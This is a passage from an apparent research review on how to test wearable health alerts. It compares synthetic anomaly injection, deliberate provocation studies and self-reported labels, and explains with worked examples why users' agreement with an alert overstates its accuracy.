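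This is direct evidence that detectors can learn from artificial abnormal heart rhythms to find real ones. But CAST needs labelled anomalies, so it can add to a small set of labels but not replace them. Every test recording contained an anomaly, which in one database took up 18% to 80% of the recording, so the scores are little guide to how often false alerts would occur in healthy people. None of the tests used wearable data. The average F1 was only 0.32 on solar power output, where anomalies are less obvious, and a slight rise in nightly heart rate may be more like those anomalies than like an abnormal heartbeat.

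Synthetic anomalies did not always need to be realistic either. Three of the six detectors compared did about as well with a pasted-in real anomaly or added random noise as with CAST.

### Changing the body instead of the data

A stronger test uses a real bodily change that starts at a known time. If researchers know when someone received a vaccine, a virus or low-oxygen air, they know when the signal should change, and they don't have to guess the shape or size of the change.

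Vaccination is the easiest of these to study because so many people get vaccinated anyway. *Inter-individual variation in objective measure of reactogenicity following COVID-19 vaccination via smartwatches* (Quer, Gadaleta and colleagues, 2022) used smartwatch data from 39,701 volunteers, 7,298 of whom reported receiving an mRNA vaccine, and compared each person's readings with their own from before vaccination. In *Development of a personalized digital biomarker of vaccine-associated reactogenicity using wearable sensors*, participants wore an ECG patch on the chest for about four days before vaccination and eight days after. The 37,279 hours of data showed small average changes in heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature and activity that lasted three to four days.

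A developer could use data like this to check whether an alert responds to a real immune reaction in people living normally. The data would not show how often the alert detects an infection, which may cause a larger or longer change. People also know when they had the vaccine and may rest afterwards, which could change their readings.

Challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, come closer to real illness. *Assessment of the Feasibility of Using Noninvasive Wearable Biometric Monitoring Sensors* (Grzesiak, Bent and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 39 volunteers were given nose drops containing H1N1 flu virus, and analyses the 31 who had enough wristband data. The volunteers wore the wristband from the day before the drops, reported symptoms twice a day and were tested daily for virus in the nose. The models compared each person's heart rate, temperature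 and movement with readings from the same time of day before the drops. Using data from the first 24 hours, the best model separated infected from uninfected volunteers with 92% accuracy, about a day before symptoms typically began. In a similar study of 18 people given a cold virus, accuracy reached 88%, but only at the time symptoms began.

The 92% accuracy excludes seven volunteers who had symptoms but little or no virus, or the reverse. The reported rates for the remaining 24 are consistent with correctly classifying 9 of 10 infected people and 13 of 14 uninfected people, so one more mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 88%. The team also fitted 25 models, covering both viruses and several time periods and definitions of infection, so the best result may be partly luck. A larger flu challenge study, *Exploring Early Pre-Symptomatic Detection of Influenza Using Continuous Monitoring*,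 included 116 people and reached 81% accuracy two days before major symptoms. Its sensor also estimated blood pressure and how much blood the heart pumps, which many consumer watches do not measure.

Even if the 92% is right, a product would face a harder task. The researchers knew when each volunteer had been exposed, while a watch has to check for illness every night. The volunteers were healthy and, in the flu study, lived in isolation, so there were probably fewer late nights and long flights to cause false alerts. Infection was also common, with 10 of the 24 infected. If sensitivity stayed at 90% and specificity at 93%, the PPV would fall from 90% in the study to 40% at the invented alert's prevalence of 5%.

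In *Evaluation of Machine Learning to Detect Influenza Using Wearable Sensor Data*, Farooq, Lim and colleagues (2024) studied flu detection outside the laboratory, in 840 Fitbit wearers who had flu-like symptoms and took a flu test at home. Of these, 201 had flu. A model that used only Fitbit data reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.85 for the best flu model by Grzesiak and colleagues. Symptoms alone gave 0.72, and adding the Fitbit data raised this only to 0.74. In a separate group of 848 people, the Fitbit data again added only about 0.01.

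Farooq and colleagues conclude that results from controlled experiments may not easily carry over to consumer devices. This is plausible, but the gap is partly due to the studies testing different things. The challenge study separated infected people from well ones, while Farooq and colleagues separated flu from other illnesses with similar symptoms. A watch could be good at detecting that someone is ill but poor at identifying the illness.

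Researchers can lower blood oxygen directly by giving volunteers less oxygen to breathe under supervision. *Evaluation of Leading Smartwatches for the Detection of Hypoxemia* compared several watches with a clinical oximeter in 18 volunteers at oxygen levels from 70% to 100%. The relevant international standard requires at least 200 paired readings across that range. Lowering oxygen this way provides a proper reference standard for the measurement, and is far better than writing 86% into a data file because it tests the sensor as well as the software.

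But the volunteers were healthy white people aged 21 to 26, so the study can't show how the watches perform on darker skin or on older people with lung disease. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device*, another laboratory tested only healthy non-smokers aged 22 to 46. These choices have good safety reasons, but Jiang, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction* that accurate readings matter most for patients with lung disease or respiratory illness. Those patients' oxygen may fall during daily activities, when they are moving and the signal is worse.

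Alcohol would be useful for the opposite kind of test, which checks that an illness alert doesn't go off when it shouldn't. If volunteers drink a measured amount on known evenings, the share of following mornings with an alert directly measures one kind of false alert. Developers could do the same with exercise, late nights or a deliberately loose strap. These tests are cheap, need no clinician, and address the assumption that an injection test is least able to check.

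### What injection tests are good for

Injection tests remain useful for checking the software itself, starting with whether the alert works at all. If a programming error adds tonight's reading to the baseline before comparing the two, or the software treats a frozen sensor as a very steady heart rate, inserting a change of known size will reveal the problem within minutes. Real illness would take months to reveal it, and without labels it might go unnoticed.

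Tests on synthetic anomalies can also establish the minimum detectable change, the smallest change that the detector finds at a stated detection rate and false-alert rate. At a threshold of 2.7, which gives the simple detector the same specificity as the invented alert, it flags 80% of one-night rises only if they reach 3.5 standard deviations. That is about 11 beats per minute for a wearer whose nightly heart rate has a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute. If the rise lasts a week and one flagged night counts as detection, about 6 beats per minute is enough for the same 80% rate.

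Injection tests are most useful alongside a provocation study. Suppose such a study found that a mild infection raises heart rate by 3 beats per minute for three nights. The detector would flag only about 13% of those infections in the same wearer, so the developer could change or abandon it without collecting any clinician labels. Failing an injection test at realistic anomaly sizes is strong evidence against the product, although passing one proves little about illness.

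Regression testing means rerunning the same tests after every software update to check that nothing has got worse. If an update accidentally raised the alert threshold, detection would fall, and the developer would see the drop before releasing the update. The tests have to cover false alerts as well as detection.

The results of Goswami and colleagues most directly support using synthetic anomalies to compare two versions of a detector. The developer should test both versions on the same inserted changes at the same rate of false alerts. Some types of change should be kept out of development, because otherwise the version that scores higher may simply be the one tuned more closely to the anomaly generator.

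## How reliable is self-report as a stand-in for a diagnosis?

To measure how often an alert finds people who are actually ill, the developer needs to know who was ill. The cheapest way to find out is to ask every wearer through the app, which costs almost nothing, and use the answers as proxy labels.

Answers collected on a fixed schedule are independent of the app's alerts, whereas someone who has just read that they may be ill may start noticing symptoms. Scheduled answers can still be wrong, in ways that depend on what the app asked.

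| Kind of report | Typical question | What a "yes" or high score shows | Ill people it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom diary | Do you have a cough, fever or headache today? | The person felt unwell that day | Those without symptoms and those who skipped the survey |
| Questionnaire score | How often have you felt down in the past two weeks? | Symptoms reached a certain level on a standard scale | Those who forget or play down their symptoms |
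| Reported diagnosis | Has a doctor told you that you have diabetes? | A clinician probably made the diagnosis at some point | Everyone undiagnosed |
| Reported test result | Have you tested positive for COVID-19? | A test probably gave that result | Everyone who took no test, or took it too early or too late |

The last column is easy to overlook because developers tend to treat everyone who didn't say yes as healthy.

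### Symptom diaries

A diary records how people feel from day to day, which suits short illnesses such as flu. Gaur (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring of Heart Rate Variability in Free-Living Conditions Using Wearable Sensors*, used a diary to check a risk score for respiratory infections. Gaur's team gave Garmin watches to 59 people, most of them police or public health staff. The score rose as a wearer's heart rate and heart rate variability moved further from their personal baseline for a similar level of activity. The team asked participants to rate 11 symptoms from 0 to 3 every day, whatever their risk score.

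Over eight months the score passed its alert threshold 29 times. The participant reported a symptom or illness for 12 of these alerts, reported none for 13, and had not filled in the survey for 4. The 12 with a symptom or illness make up 41% of all alerts, or 48% of the 25 with a survey. Any symptom counted, including headaches, tiredness and allergies, so neither figure is the positive predictive value for infection.

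The 48% is also hard to interpret because the study does not report how often participants had symptoms on days without a raised score. If they reported at least one of the 11 symptoms on half of those days, alerts sent at random would have matched a symptom about as often as the real ones did. The 48% would be impressive if they reported one on only 5% of those days.

Starting from the illnesses instead of the alerts leaves even fewer cases. Participants reported 21 bouts of flu or COVID-19, but 12 had no watch data. The score rose in 6 of the remaining 9 (67%). Gaur included rises that stayed below the alert threshold, so the alert may have caught fewer. With only nine cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 93%.

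The gaps in the data are probably not random. Some participants stopped wearing the watch when they were ill, and Gaur cites an earlier study in which only 32 of 114 people wore their devices around the time of infection. The typical participant also completed the survey on only 46% of days.

Some of the 13 alerts without symptoms may have been real infections. Gaur cites estimates that about 47% of flu cases and 40% to 45% of COVID-19 cases cause no symptoms, and the study did not require testing. Even a perfectly kept diary would therefore miss nearly half of these infections. Participants can also misidentify an illness, as one did by reporting flu before testing positive for COVID-19.

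The alert threshold came from an earlier flu challenge study, where the score had high sensitivity and no false alarms. The score may do worse in ordinary life, or the diaries may have missed infections that it caught. Gaur reasonably concludes that the score needs a large study in which laboratory tests confirm the illnesses.

### Questionnaire scores

A standard questionnaire asks everyone the same questions and adds up the answers, so it is less vague than a diary. Self-report also comes closer to a diagnosis in mental health than in other areas of medicine, because clinicians diagnose depression largely from what patients tell them.

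Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Anomaly Detection Framework for Monitoring Depression and Anxiety*, tested whether Fitbit data could be used to detect worsening symptoms. Participants, most of them in the UK, regularly filled in two questionnaires, the PHQ-8 for depression (scored from 0 to 24) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21). The team selected 2,023 people who had scored below 5 on both for at least eight weeks in a row, and used their sleep, step and resting heart rate data from those periods to train a model to reproduce a normal week. A week that the model reproduces badly is probably unusual.

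The team defined an event as a score at least 5 points above the person's healthy average, and found 393 events in 341 people. The model had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.73, but the scoring was generous. Each event covers 35 days, from 21 days before the questionnaire to 14 days after it, and one flagged seven-day window anywhere in that period counts as a detection. This scoring method, called point adjustment, can make random guesses look good.

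At the team's chosen threshold, the model flags about 5% of normal windows. A 35-day period contains 29 overlapping windows, so if they were independent, a healthy person would have a 77% chance of at least one flag. The real figure is lower because overlapping windows resemble each other, but five separate weeks alone would give 23%. The recall of 0.88 means little without knowing how often healthy people are flagged over the same period. The team also tried several thresholds and reported the one that did best on these same events.

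The precision of 0.73 has a similar problem, in that it is not the PPV that users of such an alert would see. At a 5% rate, the 314,960 days in the healthy periods would produce about 15,700 flagged windows. The 393 events contain only about 11,400 windows, so even if the model flagged all of them, fewer than half of its flags would fall within an event.

The label itself has weaknesses. The questionnaires ask about the past two weeks as a whole, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, someone with moderate symptoms may have ordinary days in that time. A 5-point rise may be clinically meaningful, as they argue, but it is not a diagnosis. A rise from 1 to 6 counts as an event although the person's symptoms are still mild. Only 34 of the 248 rises in depression scores were 10 points or more, and the model did somewhat better on those.

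Something other than depression can also change both the answers and the watch data. The PHQ-8 asks about tiredness, sleep and appetite, so a bad flu could raise both the depression score and resting heart rate. The team kept reported COVID-19 infections out of the healthy periods but had no record of other illnesses, heavy workloads or travel, so an alert triggered by flu could look like an alert for depression.

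### Reported diagnoses

Asking people which conditions they have is quick, and their answers are stable. Schuetz and colleagues compared answers that the same OpenMHC participants gave at different times. The last column below shows how often two answers would match by chance, calculated from the chance-corrected agreement they report.

| Condition | People | Average time between answers | Same answer | Expected by chance |
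|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 963 | 17 weeks | 98.5% | About 90% |
| Hypertension | 963 | 17 weeks | 93.1% | About 60% |
| Sleep disorder | 2,040 | 35 weeks | 92.2% | About 74% |

Agreement between repeated answers shows that people answer consistently, not that they answer correctly. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure will say no in spring and again in autumn, which raises the agreement rate. Schuetz and colleagues also compared the answers with separate reports of medication and found 96.2% agreement for hypertension and 97.9% for diabetes. But people with an undiagnosed condition don't take medication for it, so this comparison misses them too. Schuetz and colleagues say that these checks do not establish clinical validity and cannot rule out systematic misreporting.

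What a label means also depends on how the question is worded. The hypertension label comes from asking people whether they are receiving treatment for high blood pressure, so someone who has a diagnosis but no treatment should answer no. The sleep duration label comes from asking people how much sleep they think they need, so a model could predict it perfectly without measuring how long anyone sleeps.

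The timing is also loose, since the benchmark includes a person in the medical condition tasks if they have usable sensor data on at least one day within a year before or after the survey. *TimeCap* (2026), which reuses these labels, repeats the warning that they do not come from clinical examination or diagnostic testing. Projects that reuse labels can easily omit such warnings.

Self-reports of a recent diagnosis for a specific complaint should be more reliable. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) used such reports as the correct answers when evaluating a chatbot that gave Fitbit users a list of possible diagnoses after they described their symptoms. Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, 1,228 (9%) reported a diagnosis from a health professional, either straight away or two weeks later.

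Three family doctors then reviewed 517 of these cases, which took more than 250 hours. For each case, two of them read the conversation without the AI's suggestions, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor checked which of the doctors' and AI's lists contained the reported diagnosis, without knowing who had written them. The AI's list contained it more often than the doctors' lists did (odds ratio 2.56).

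The doctors' review makes the reference diagnoses seem more reliable than they are. The doctors never examined the participants, so they could judge whether a reported diagnosis fitted the conversation but not whether it was true. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reported outdated or mistaken diagnoses or misrepresented what a clinician told them. They also cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters lead to a diagnostic error. The study therefore measures how often a list contains the diagnosis that a participant reported receiving from a doctor.

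Participants also saw the AI's list before they reported a diagnosis. Some may have mentioned the AI's suggestion at an appointment and influenced the doctor, or remembered the AI's term instead of the doctor's. Either effect would favour the AI over the reviewing doctors, whose lists participants had not seen.

People who report a diagnosis may differ from those who don't. Breda and colleagues tried to predict who would report one from demographics and type of illness, and largely failed (area under the ROC curve of 0.59). This suggests that the two groups differed little in age and type of illness, but the people who saw a doctor may still have been more seriously ill.

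The team then labelled all 13,917 people with the AI's first suggested diagnosis and looked for links between these labels and their Fitbit data. The links were strongest for respiratory infections, with an odds ratio above 7 for flu. In the 1,546 people labelled with a respiratory infection, heart rate, sleep and other readings shifted in the days before they described their symptoms. This is good evidence that reported symptoms carry real information, because the sensor readings come from a separate source. Individual labels can still be wrong, though. The AI's full list of suggestions contained the reported diagnosis about 78% of the time, so the first suggestion matched it at most that often.

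### Reported test results

A self-reported positive test is usually strong evidence. The main weakness of relying on reported test results is that few people take tests. Gaur cites a study of 30,529 people in spring 2020 in which only 8.7% of those with symptoms went on to have a COVID-19 test. If infected people got tested at that rate, a label based on reported positives would miss more than nine in ten symptomatic infections, and probably an even larger share of asymptomatic ones.

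Developers can exclude untested people to avoid counting them as healthy. But people mostly take tests because they feel ill, so the comparison group consists largely of people with some other illness. In the flu study by Farooq and colleagues, which had this design, Fitbit data alone did little better than guessing. A product for the general public also needs to be tested on people who feel well.

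People can make mistakes when they type in their own measurements. OpenMHC participants entered their own blood pressure and cholesterol. Schuetz and colleagues swapped the two blood pressure values when the diastolic was higher than the systolic. The US and the UK use different units for cholesterol, so the team had to infer which unit each person had used from their country, their postcode or the number itself.

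Even a correct self-reported blood pressure value may be a single reading from weeks earlier, while Apple's validation study averaged 30 days of home measurements. Only about a quarter of people with usable sensor data had a blood pressure value from around the same time. People who know their blood pressure are also probably not typical.

### What a wrong report does to measured sensitivity

Suppose the developer of the invented alert has no reference standard and asks all 10,000 wearers whether they have the condition. In this example, self-report has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that 60% of wearers with the condition say yes, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that 95% of those without it say no.

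| Invented example | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Do not have it | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

Most of the people who say yes (475 of 775) do not have the condition, for the same reason that most of the people the alert flags do not have it.

The developer then measures sensitivity as the share of these 775 people whom the alert flags. If the alert's errors are independent of the wearers' errors, it flags 40% of the 300 who have the condition (120 people) and 10% of the 475 who don't (about 48). That makes about 168 of 775, so the alert seems to have a sensitivity of 22% when its true sensitivity is 40%.

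To write this as a formula, let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the true sensitivity and specificity of the alert, and Sr and Cr those of the wearers' reports:

Apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Sr + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Cr)] ÷ [p × Sr + (1 − p)(1 − Cr)]

The denominator is the share of wearers who say yes. The numerator is the share who say yes and also get an alert, with the first term covering those with the condition and the second those without.

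If only 300 of the 775 people who report a condition have it, a perfect detector would flag just those 300, and its apparent sensitivity measured against self-report would be 39%. A detector that flagged everybody would score 100%. A developer who tunes an alert to raise apparent sensitivity may therefore make the alert less accurate.

The two kinds of reporting error have very different effects:

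| Reports' sensitivity | Reports' specificity | Invented alert seems to detect | Perfect detector seems to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% | 95% | 25% | 49% |
| 60% | 99% | 33% | 76% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Reducing false reports of illness from 5% to 1% makes the sensitivity estimate much more accurate, while persuading more people who are ill to say yes hardly improves it. If nobody says yes by mistake, the measured sensitivity is correct even if 40% of ill people say no, as long as those who say yes are typical of the rest. A strict question ("Have you had a positive test?") is therefore better for measuring sensitivity than a loose one ("Have you felt unwell?").

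Ill people who say no still distort the PPV. Even if no healthy people said yes, only 120 of the 1,150 people flagged by the invented alert would say yes. The other 80 correct alerts would count as false, so the PPV would appear to be 10% instead of 17%.

Reported diagnoses cannot stand in for clinical ones when a product is meant for people without a diagnosis, as Apple's hypertension feature is. People in that group who have the condition have no diagnosis to report, so Sr is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − Sp. The invented alert would appear to detect 10% of cases whatever its true sensitivity, and a perfect detector would appear to detect none.

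The formula assumes that the alert's errors are independent of errors in self-report, but they often aren't. People who are more seriously ill are probably more likely both to notice it and to trigger the alert. Suppose the invented alert flags 180 of the 300 ill people who report their illness and only 20 of the 200 who don't. Its true sensitivity is still 40%, but measured against self-report it would look like 60% if no healthy people reported being ill.

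Errors among healthy people can also be linked, as in the example of flu and depression. If the alert flagged 40% of the 475 people who wrongly say yes, its apparent sensitivity would be 40%. This would match the true value only by coincidence, because 190 of the 310 apparent detections would be people without the condition. Sensitivity estimated from self-report can therefore be too low or too high, and correcting it requires some outside knowledge of how accurate the reports are.

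### The Garmin stress score

The formula also assumes that the question and the alert concern the same condition, which is doubtful for stress. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, the team asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch uses heart rate, heart rate variability and activity to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100. The team averaged this score over the half-hour around each answer and compared the average with the answer, within each person.

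Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, each extra point of self-reported stress was associated with an increase of only 0.49 points in the watch's score. Moving from 1 to 7 on the self-report scale would add about 3 points, while one person's watch score typically varies by about 22. The team tried 15 ways of averaging the sensor data, and none gave an increase of more than 0.67 points per point of reported stress. For many students, the estimated relationship was negative, with lower watch scores when they reported more stress.

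The same study compared two other pairs of measures. In the table, 0 means no association.

| What students reported | What the watch measured | Standardised association |
|---|---|---|
| Stress now | Stress score | 0.026 |
| Tiredness now | "Body Battery", an estimate of energy reserves | −0.082 |
| Quality of last night's sleep | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |

The tiredness figure should be negative, because a higher Body Battery means more energy, but it is still weak.

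The Garmin stress score could be at fault. Its algorithm is proprietary, and 57% of values were 25 or below, the range Garmin labels as resting. Many were exactly 25, which Siepe and colleagues suggest may be a way to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains that the score also has gaps because the software stops estimating stress when it detects physical activity. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of research on students, includes a study in which plain heart rate had the strongest link with reported stress, while the Garmin score predicted it only marginally. Garmin's processing may therefore be losing useful information.

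The reports have faults too. A single question is a crude measure of stress, and the average answer was 2.4 out of 7, which leaves little room for variation. The study also excluded people with moderate to high levels of depression, who might have given a wider range of answers. But the same students' answers about sleep agreed with the watch data to some extent, so careless answering or broken watches can't be the whole explanation.

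The biggest problem is probably that "stress" can mean one thing in a watch's score and another in a wearer's self-report. Heart rate rises with excitement as well as worry, and Khaleej Times' *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025) reports that, according to Garmin's website, public speaking and running upstairs both raise it. Siepe and colleagues cite a study that linked the Garmin score to positive moods of moderate and high intensity, but not to agitated negative ones. They also cite a vaccination study with the same watch, in which stress scores rose even in people who reported no side effects. The watch was probably detecting a real change in the body that the wearer would not call stress.

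Self-reported stress has some connection with the body. *Predicting stress in first-year college students using sleep data from wearable devices* followed 525 students who answered weekly questions about stress. Each extra hour of sleep a night was associated with 38% lower odds of moderate to high stress, and each extra beat per minute of resting heart rate with 3.6% higher odds. Weekly averages may show links that are not visible in half an hour of data. But poor sleep can cause stress or result from it, so these findings do not show that a watch can detect stress itself.

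A third measurement, such as an ECG recorded while volunteers do a stressful task, would help to separate the explanations. If the watch's readings followed the ECG but not the volunteers' reported feelings, the sensor would be working but "stress" would be the wrong word for what it measures. The developer could then defend a message such as "your heart rate variability is lower than usual", but not "you are stressed", because the Garmin score is a poor guide to how the wearer feels.

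## Why is user agreement with an alert not detection accuracy?

An app can ask people who have just had an alert whether it was right, rather than asking every wearer the same questions on a schedule. User agreement is the share of alerts that these people say are right or fit how they feel. It is as easy to collect as scheduled answers, and it resembles PPV because both are shares of the alerts. But PPV depends on a reference standard, while user agreement depends on what the wearer thinks after reading the alert.

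Ta, Salgin and colleagues (2026), in *Ride, Track, and Recover*, tested a watch app for US military veterans with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The software looks for hyperarousal, a state of being constantly on edge, in heart rate and movement data. When it detects an episode, the watch asks whether to record a stress moment, and the veteran taps Yes or No. The team then calculated what it calls perceived precision:

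Perceived precision = Yes answers ÷ (Yes answers + No answers)

In the paper's formula, Yes answers are "true positives" and No answers are "false positives". Those terms normally describe a comparison with a reference standard, but this study had none for the alerts. The word "perceived" is a fair warning of this, but someone quoting the result could easily leave it out.

Veterans with more severe symptoms confirmed a larger share of their alerts. The detector may have been right more often for them, because people who are often on edge are more likely to be on edge when an alert arrives. Or they may have been more willing to say yes to any question about stress. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the analysis included only 14 people.

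### Missed cases

User agreement covers only the alerts that went off. In the invented example, 300 of the 500 people with the condition never get an alert, so they have nothing to agree or disagree with. If the developer made the alert so strict that it flagged only 20 people with the condition and 95 without it, sensitivity would fall from 40% to 4%. The PPV would still be 17%, and user agreement would stay the same if wearers answered as before.

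The veterans' app let wearers double-tap the watch to report stressful moments, which can reveal some episodes that the software missed. This works only for episodes that people notice and report, so it would not work for high blood pressure, which most people cannot feel.

### How an alert changes the answer

Even for the alerts that did go off, the answers are not independent evidence, because the wearers have already seen the software's assessment. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) reports an experiment on this effect. The researchers told 12 people that an algorithm called the E-meter would assess how positive or negative their writing was. Each person wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge on the screen moved as they typed. The gauge actually moved up or down at random with every word of more than four letters.

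Users gave the algorithm's accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. Many had tested it as they wrote. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it recognised pleasant words. Another explained a mismatch by writing "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the algorithm could detect feelings they had left out of the text.

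Springer and colleagues call this a small pilot. Four of the 12 participants came from the team's own contacts, and the team changed the system after each of them. The study had no working meter for comparison. It therefore shows that users can rate a meaningless output favourably, but not how often this happens or how much better a real detector would do. Still, the participants were judging their own mood, about which they should have been hard to fool.

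In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) later built a working E-meter, a tool that estimates mood from writing, using 6,249 short diary entries that people had rated for mood. Its estimates were off by about 16 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100. When the screen also showed how the model had scored each word, some participants thought the tool more accurate and others less. The model was the same in both versions, so a developer could change perceived accuracy by redesigning the screen.

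The wording of a message can also affect whether users agree with it. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) describes an experiment with a real signal, skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The system presented the signal to 64 participants as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation. The label significantly influenced which emotions participants thought they were feeling. They described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had privileged information about their emotions. If an app had then asked "Does this fit how you feel?", participants would probably have said yes too often under either label, although at most one label could describe the same state well.

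The experiment closest to the use of a consumer wearable involved sleep scores. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) reports on 63 people with insomnia who wore a watch that appeared to measure their sleep. When they got up, the watch showed a sham score, good for 31 of them and bad for 32, which the researchers had assigned at random. By evening, the group with the bad score reported feeling less alert and more tired.

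| Evening measure | Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported alertness | 0.79 | Yes |
| Reported sleepiness and fatigue | 0.55 | Yes |
| Computer test of attention to sleep-related material | 0.20 | No |
| Computer test of vigilance | 0.12 | No |

If the fatigue ratings in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, about 61% of participants would have felt more tired than average after a bad sham score or less tired than average after a good one. If participants had ignored the scores, that figure would be 50%. A developer who asked these participants whether the score fitted how they felt could therefore get agreement above chance even if the watch had measured nothing.

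The computer tests suggest that the score changed how people judged their day more than how well they functioned. This is uncertain because, with about 32 people in each group, the vigilance result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.6 standard deviations. Even if a bad score does make people less alert, it contains no information about how they slept.

The effect may not apply to everyone. *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, a pilot study of healthy sleepers by Robson, Ellis and Elder, found that false reports of poor sleep did not change how active people's minds were before sleep or how continuous they felt their sleep was. People with insomnia already worry about sleep, so a bad score may affect them more. The two studies also differ in that one measured daytime symptoms and the other measured the experience of falling and staying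 asleep.

*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) reports a similar mixture in interviews with smartwatch users. One person was satisfied with their sleep until the watch rated it poorly, and then felt they hadn't slept so well. But 14 participants ignored such mismatches because they trusted their own feelings. An agreement rate therefore combines people who judge the alert by how they feel with people whose feelings change to match it, in proportions the developer doesn't know.

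A wearer can even take a disagreement with the device as evidence that it is accurate. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a chatbot that used ring data to help people manage stress. Asked when the ring had been accurate, one participant said it had helped them realise that stress can be "somewhat invisible". The ring may have been right, but the participant had no feeling of stress to compare with its reading, so the answer reflects trust in the ring, not a check of its accuracy.

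### What prompted answers do to the invented example

Suppose the developer of the invented alert asks all 1,150 flagged wearers whether they have symptoms and counts every yes as a confirmed alert. As in the previous section, 120 of the 200 wearers who have the condition say yes. If 5% of the 950 wearers without it also say yes, the developer counts about 168 alerts as confirmed, or 15% of the total.

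Now suppose the alert makes people pay attention to ordinary tiredness or a slight headache, and 30% of the false alarms say yes.

| Invented alert | With the condition, say yes | Without it, say yes | User agreement | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert prompts nobody | 120 of 200 | 48 of 950 | 15% | 17% |
| The alert prompts some healthy wearers | 120 of 200 | 285 of 950 | 35% | 17% |

Agreement has more than doubled, but the detector has not changed. In general, if *a* is the share of correctly flagged wearers who say yes and *b* the share of wrongly flagged ones who do:

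User agreement = PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *b*

Most alerts in this example are false alarms, so *b* has almost five times as much weight as *a*. A detector with twice the PPV would raise agreement only from 15% to 24% if *b* stayed at 5%. The developer could raise agreement more by rewriting the message so that healthy people recognise themselves in it, for example by adding "you may also feel tired".

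The 15% agreement rate is close to the true PPV of 17% only because the 48 healthy wearers who say yes partly offset the 80 ill ones who say no. If nobody could feel the illness, ill wearers would be no more likely than healthy ones to say yes (*a* would be no higher than *b*), and the agreement rate would give no information about the detector's accuracy.

Many wearers will also ignore the question. The veterans' formula counts only Yes and No answers, so it leaves out unanswered alerts. If 80% of the 405 people who agree with the invented alert respond, but only 30% of the 745 who disagree do, the app receives 324 yeses and about 224 noes. Agreement among those who answered is then 59%, more than three times the PPV.

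### Ratings of quality in recent studies

Researchers often ask people to rate a system's output, which is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake the rating for accuracy. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system, SAGE, in which several AI agents examine a signal, mark the anomalies and write a report. The data came from web traffic and computer infrastructure, with some synthetic examples, not from wearables. Ten people with technical experience rated reports on 25 samples on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which of four systems had written them. SAGE averaged 4.18.

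The raters could see the true position of each anomaly next to the system's answer. Their accuracy ratings put the four systems in the same order as the benchmark scores did:

| System | Average F1 by point on three benchmarks | Raters' average score for accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 66% | 4.17 |
| LLMAD | 46% | 3.77 |
| TSAD-Agents | 23% | 2.89 |
| TAMA | 8% | 2.21 |

People can evidently judge accuracy fairly well when shown the right answer. Wearers never see it, so a similar rating from them would be much weaker evidence. Usefulness is also separate from accuracy, and one rater gave LLMAD an average of 4.00 for accuracy but 1.88 for usefulness. Kang and colleagues say that the study evaluates perceived quality on these cases, not verified causes or results in practice.

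*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026; LMICs are low- and middle-income countries) tested Guardian Angel, a cheap wristband without a screen that sends its readings to a chatbot on WhatsApp. Twenty university students used it for 96 hours and answered the same questions before and after. On a five-point scale, their average trust in AI rose from 3.25 to 3.80, and their average rating of how well they understood health data rose from 3.05 to 3.60. Neither question measured whether the readings were right or whether the students interpreted them correctly, and the study had no comparison group.

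The team measured accuracy separately, using recordings of 22 healthy people from the same family of sensor. The language model's heart rate estimates were off by 12 beats per minute on average. The standard algorithm did worse, with an average error of 22 and no value for 30% of the recordings. But an error of 12 is still three times the 4-beat rise that triggered the COVID-19 alert by Alavi and colleagues. Averaging many readings would remove some of the error, but a single reading could still mislead someone. One student who was surprised by a high heart rate said "my judgment is quite wrong", but with errors of that size, the wristband may have been wrong instead.

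Ahsan and colleagues say that their system's values are not clinical-grade, that nobody should use them for diagnosis, and that producing a reading for every recording is different from producing a correct one. They make a stronger claim about behaviour, that a system like theirs can "foster healthier habits", although the students' rating of how proactive they were rose only from 2.90 to 3.00.

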